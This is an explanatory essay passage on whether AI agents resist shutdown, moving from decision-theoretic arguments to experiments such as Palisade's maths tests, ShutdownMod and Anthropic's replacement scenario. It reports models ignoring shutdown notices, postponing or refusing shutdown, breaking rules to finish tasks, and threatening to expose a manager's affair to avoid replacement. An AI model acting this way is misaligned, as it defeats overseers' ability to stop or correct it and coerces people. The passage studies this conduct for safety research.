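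Maximising expected utility gave the coffee robot a reason to disable its switch, but here it supports deference, because it ensures that the agent values free information. Designers could therefore avoid the other decision rules. Neth regards that as a significant drawback, since many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want their AI agents to be so too.

### A "no" that may have been a "yes"

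Even an agent that meets all the conditions of Good's theorem may refuse to defer, as in Neth's example of the noisy channel. With values from −10 to 90, the booking is good for Alice with probability 0.9 and is then worth 45 on average. Otherwise it is worth −5 on average. If the channel reverses her answer with probability e, deferring is worth

0.9(1 − e) × 45 + 0.1e × (−5) = 40.5 − 41e.

Booking at once is worth 40, which gives the threshold of about 1.2 per cent.

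| Error rate | Book at once | Defer to the answer | Hear the answer, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40.50 | 40.50 |
| 1% | 40 | 40.09 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 40 | 39.68 | 40 |
| 5% | 40 | 38.45 | 40 |

Good's theorem still holds, since hearing Alice's answer before deciding is never worse than booking at once. But an agent that is willing to hear an answer can still act against it, and deferring stops Rob from booking after a "no". At an error rate of 2 per cent, a booking that Alice seems to reject is still worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob would go ahead with it. Neth likewise puts the value of learning at 40 at this rate and the value of deferring slightly below 40.

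A better microphone might fix the communication channel, but Alice could still lie about what she wants or deceive herself. Designers could program Rob to assume her answers are always accurate, but Neth objects that an agent with such a poor model of people would do badly at many tasks, such as Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with and deceive one another.

The more confident Rob is, the lower the error rate he will tolerate. The limit was about 31 per cent when he considered values from −40 to 60 equally likely. If he considers values from −1 to 99 equally likely, an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 is enough to make him book without asking.

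If Rob's confidence is justified, Alice loses little when he doesn't ask, and may even gain. But deference was supposed to protect people when designers are wrong about what those people want. Once answers can mislead, that protection depends on Rob's prior beliefs about Alice's preferences, which may be as hard to specify correctly as a reward function. In an example Neth takes from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would approve, and doubts that their answer would be reliable, it carries out the plan without asking.

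## Language models told that they will be shut down mid-task

The agents in the earlier cases came with a reward or utility function, so we could work out what they would do. Language models don't use such a function while they work. Developers use rewards to adjust a model during training, and the finished model produces text and commands in response to its instructions and whatever else it has read. Nobody can look up the model's V_on, but experiments can test whether it behaves like the coffee robot, which disables its switch when p(V_on − V_off) is greater than c.

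### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known test, published as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). They gave thirteen leading models maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, the model saw a notice that fetching the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

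Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. In the coffee robot's terms, p was close to 1 and c was close to 0, so even a slight preference for finishing the problems would have been enough.

He finds the effect of instructions more surprising. When the user told the models to allow shutdown, GPT-5's rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 per cent when it was also told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2 per cent when Grok 4 was told that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

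An agent that valued only maths would have ignored all these instructions, so if the models have anything like a utility function, it must also give weight to what the user says about shutdown.

### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, studied a similar setting with Google DeepMind's interpretability team, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it fetched the next problem immediately. A model that tried to save its work or submit its answers early failed, so their rates are not comparable with those of Schlatter and colleagues.

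| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice | 7% |
| In advance, to comply with any shutdown notice | 84% |
| In advance, that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after submitting its answers | 100% |

The third instruction also told the model to keep fetching problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating inaction as compliance. Given this instruction, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the resistance might return in a larger sample or a modified setting.

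Thorstad takes the fourth result as a sign that models comply when they know the reason for a shutdown. But the test added that reason to an instruction that already produced full compliance, so the result can't show that the reason helped. The test was designed to see whether a greater threat would provoke resistance, and the threat did not.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was often unsure what its users wanted. It considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of the failures without advance warning, and in 89 per cent of the rarer failures that followed a warning. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it safely.

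Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than an innate drive to survive. However, the coffee robot has no such drive either, and it would also accept shutdown once it had delivered the coffee. Unclear instructions and the coffee robot's reasoning therefore both predict full compliance after the maths is finished. A commenter raised a related objection that a model might see that avoiding shutdown helps with its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers replied that such reasoning about an assigned task differs from a general tendency to self-preservation, and that only the general tendency would carry over to situations where the user had given clear priorities.

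### ShutdownMod

The most extensive evidence comes from ShutdownMod, which Biyani and colleagues released in October 2026. It cuts off a recording of an agent partway through a task, inserts a request to shut down and records what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its trusted operator. The researchers blocked further work on the task, so the test measures what a model tries to do.

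The experiment covered seven models and used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a command line) and SWE-chat (sessions with real developers). Each recording had six versions of the request and ten interruption points, for a total of 63,000 planned tests. The first three columns of figures below give the percentage of responses in which a model postponed, refused or tried to carry on working. The last column comes from a smaller set of runs in which the model could not check who had sent the request.

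| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek stopped in 71.5 per cent of its responses, and in another 20 per cent it neither stopped nor clearly continued.

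Some of this behaviour is sensible caution, because an outsider could easily stop a model that obeys every message about shutdown. In 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the model described the request as suspicious, though few of these models used the signature check. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. Without a signature check, Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

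In 61 per cent of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model had verified the request, so suspicion doesn't explain them. In one such case, Kimi postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. Across the three sources, the model explicitly put the task first in between 12 and 26 per cent of non-compliant responses. In about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, the model carried on without giving a justification.

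### Observations that would separate the explanations

A model might keep working because it weighs V_on against V_off, because it is unclear which of two instructions has priority, or because training has made it tend to finish tasks. These explanations predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes the amount of work left, what the model loses by resisting, or the reason for the shutdown.

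| Explanation | Amount of work left | Loss from resisting | Reason for shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing V_on against V_off | Resistance depends on the reward still to come | Resistance ends when the loss is too large | Resistance falls if the work no longer has value |
| Unclear instructions | Matters only once the task is finished | Little effect | Matters if it shows which instruction has priority |
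| Habit of finishing | Little effect until the task is finished | Little effect | Little effect |

An agent rewarded only on completion should resist shutdown more as it gets closer to finishing, because it has less work left to do before the reward, while one rewarded at every step should resist less, because it has less reward left to lose. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2 per cent in the last, and claims to be nearly finished became more common. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and ended at 1.9 per cent, while on SWE-chat it hardly changed. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 22 to 3 per cent, mostly because it treated fewer of the requests as suspicious. No single account of the remaining reward fits all these results, although position in a recording is only a rough measure of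 the work left.

The effect of the stated reason on compliance gives the weighing explanation some support. In one version of the request, the reason was that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the model's changes, which should bring V_on down to about V_off. This version had the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three sources. On Terminal-Bench the rate was 1.1 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for a scheduled shutdown. But a plain "stop now", with no reason, had a rate of only 1.7 per cent, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the cancelled-task version. The gap between these two versions was wider on SWE-chat, at 0.3 against 2.7 per cent. However, nearly half of the non-compliant replies to "stop now" on SWE-chat came from models that agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Without those replies, the rate would be about 1.5 per cent.

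The versions also differ in more than the reasons they give. One warned the model that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and told it to stop. Some models took this as a deadline. Kimi, for example, responded that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Neither ShutdownMod nor the maths experiments varied what a model would lose by resisting. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) came closer to this with a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but picking 3 also leads to shutdown, so avoiding shutdown loses at least one point. The severity of the shutdown ranged from 0 to 10, and similar games replaced shutdown with deletion, human oversight or one of three other consequences. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, 23 showed a statistically significant response to severity, but only five showed a coherent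 trade-off, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

The experiments also varied whether further rounds would follow. An agent that wanted only points would lose nothing if it were shut down after the final round, and would lose more if many rounds remained. The models' choices did not fit this pattern of strategic reasoning. However, the models were choosing numbers in a described game and may not have treated the shutdown as real.

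### Habits from training

Several results show that instructions and training can produce resistance without any calculation about shutdown. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. Telling the models to finish the task, and prompting them again whenever they stopped, raised the violation rate from 32.2 to 43.6 per cent when the rules appeared in internal documents, and from 4.7 to 8.5 per cent when the user stated the same rules directly.

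The models in Unfinished-Bench had nearly always seen the rule before they broke it. Lee and colleagues suggest that models prioritise the user's instructions over rules they find elsewhere. This test did not involve shutdown, but it is relevant to the maths experiments, where the task came from the user and the shutdown notice came from the software environment. An agent that cared only about outcomes would not treat a rule differently because of where it had read it.

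Developers also train some models to persist at tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. While staff were trying out one such model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed and paused access to the model. Training can also instil opposition to shutdown more directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single answers that treated continued operation as worth preserving. In longer conversations, these models argued against shutdown, citing unfinished work and lost working relationships.

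Evidence that one factor raises a model's resistance to shutdown doesn't rule out other factors. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) added to its test prompts a line emphasising the model's mission, its own value or its long-term interests. Each of these lines made every tested model more likely to choose a risky action when its survival was threatened.

The results of one experiment are hard to explain by an unfinished task alone. Researchers at Anthropic gave models fictional emails revealing that a company planned to replace them and that the manager responsible was having an affair. Most of the models threatened to expose the affair, even when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities. If those priorities were all that mattered, V_off would have been about as high as V_on, as it is for a coffee robot whose colleague will bring the cup. Some models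 expressed doubt about the claim that the replacement had the same priorities, which would make V_off lower than V_on again, while others stated that self-preservation was critical. The researchers thought the threats probably came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

### Whether models have utilities that guide their actions

Models' choices can be consistent enough to fit a utility function. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models' economic choices against axioms including completeness, transitivity and continuity. Its results broadly support treating models as agents with stable preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular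 ones.

A utility ranking that predicts a model's choices may not affect its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. A utility ranking fitted to these choices predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time, so the models could write better when told to.

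The coffee robot argument works only if the utilities that describe the robot's preferences also drive its actions. A language model might consistently rank staying on above being off when asked, yet do nothing to stay on during a task. It might also keep working after a shutdown request without any such ranking. Current evidence fits a mixture of instruction-following, habit and some reasoning about the task better than it fits a single utility function that the model maximises everywhere.

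### Caution and concern

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from the maths experiment that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, it was a single study of a single task, most of the resistance that remained despite instructions came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions could remove it. ShutdownMod weakens the second and third reasons. It covers many tasks, and its highest rates of resistance come from Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, while the newer Grok 4.6 almost always complied when it could check the request. The first reason still holds, because ShutdownMod also used ordinary software work.

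Rajamanoharan and Nanda see a risk of accidents even if no model has a drive to survive, since users can't specify in advance what a model should do in every situation. Biyani and colleagues are concerned that their test would score a model as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown. They also note that they tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and that a model pursuing a harmful goal acquired in training might resist more.

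The Chinese news report *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (IT之家, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was working as a research assistant when it read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It left handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, then used the key to move itself to the new system. The handover notes raise V_off because the work can continue without the model, whereas the move kept the model running. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider the behaviour misaligned, but said that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other failures more serious.
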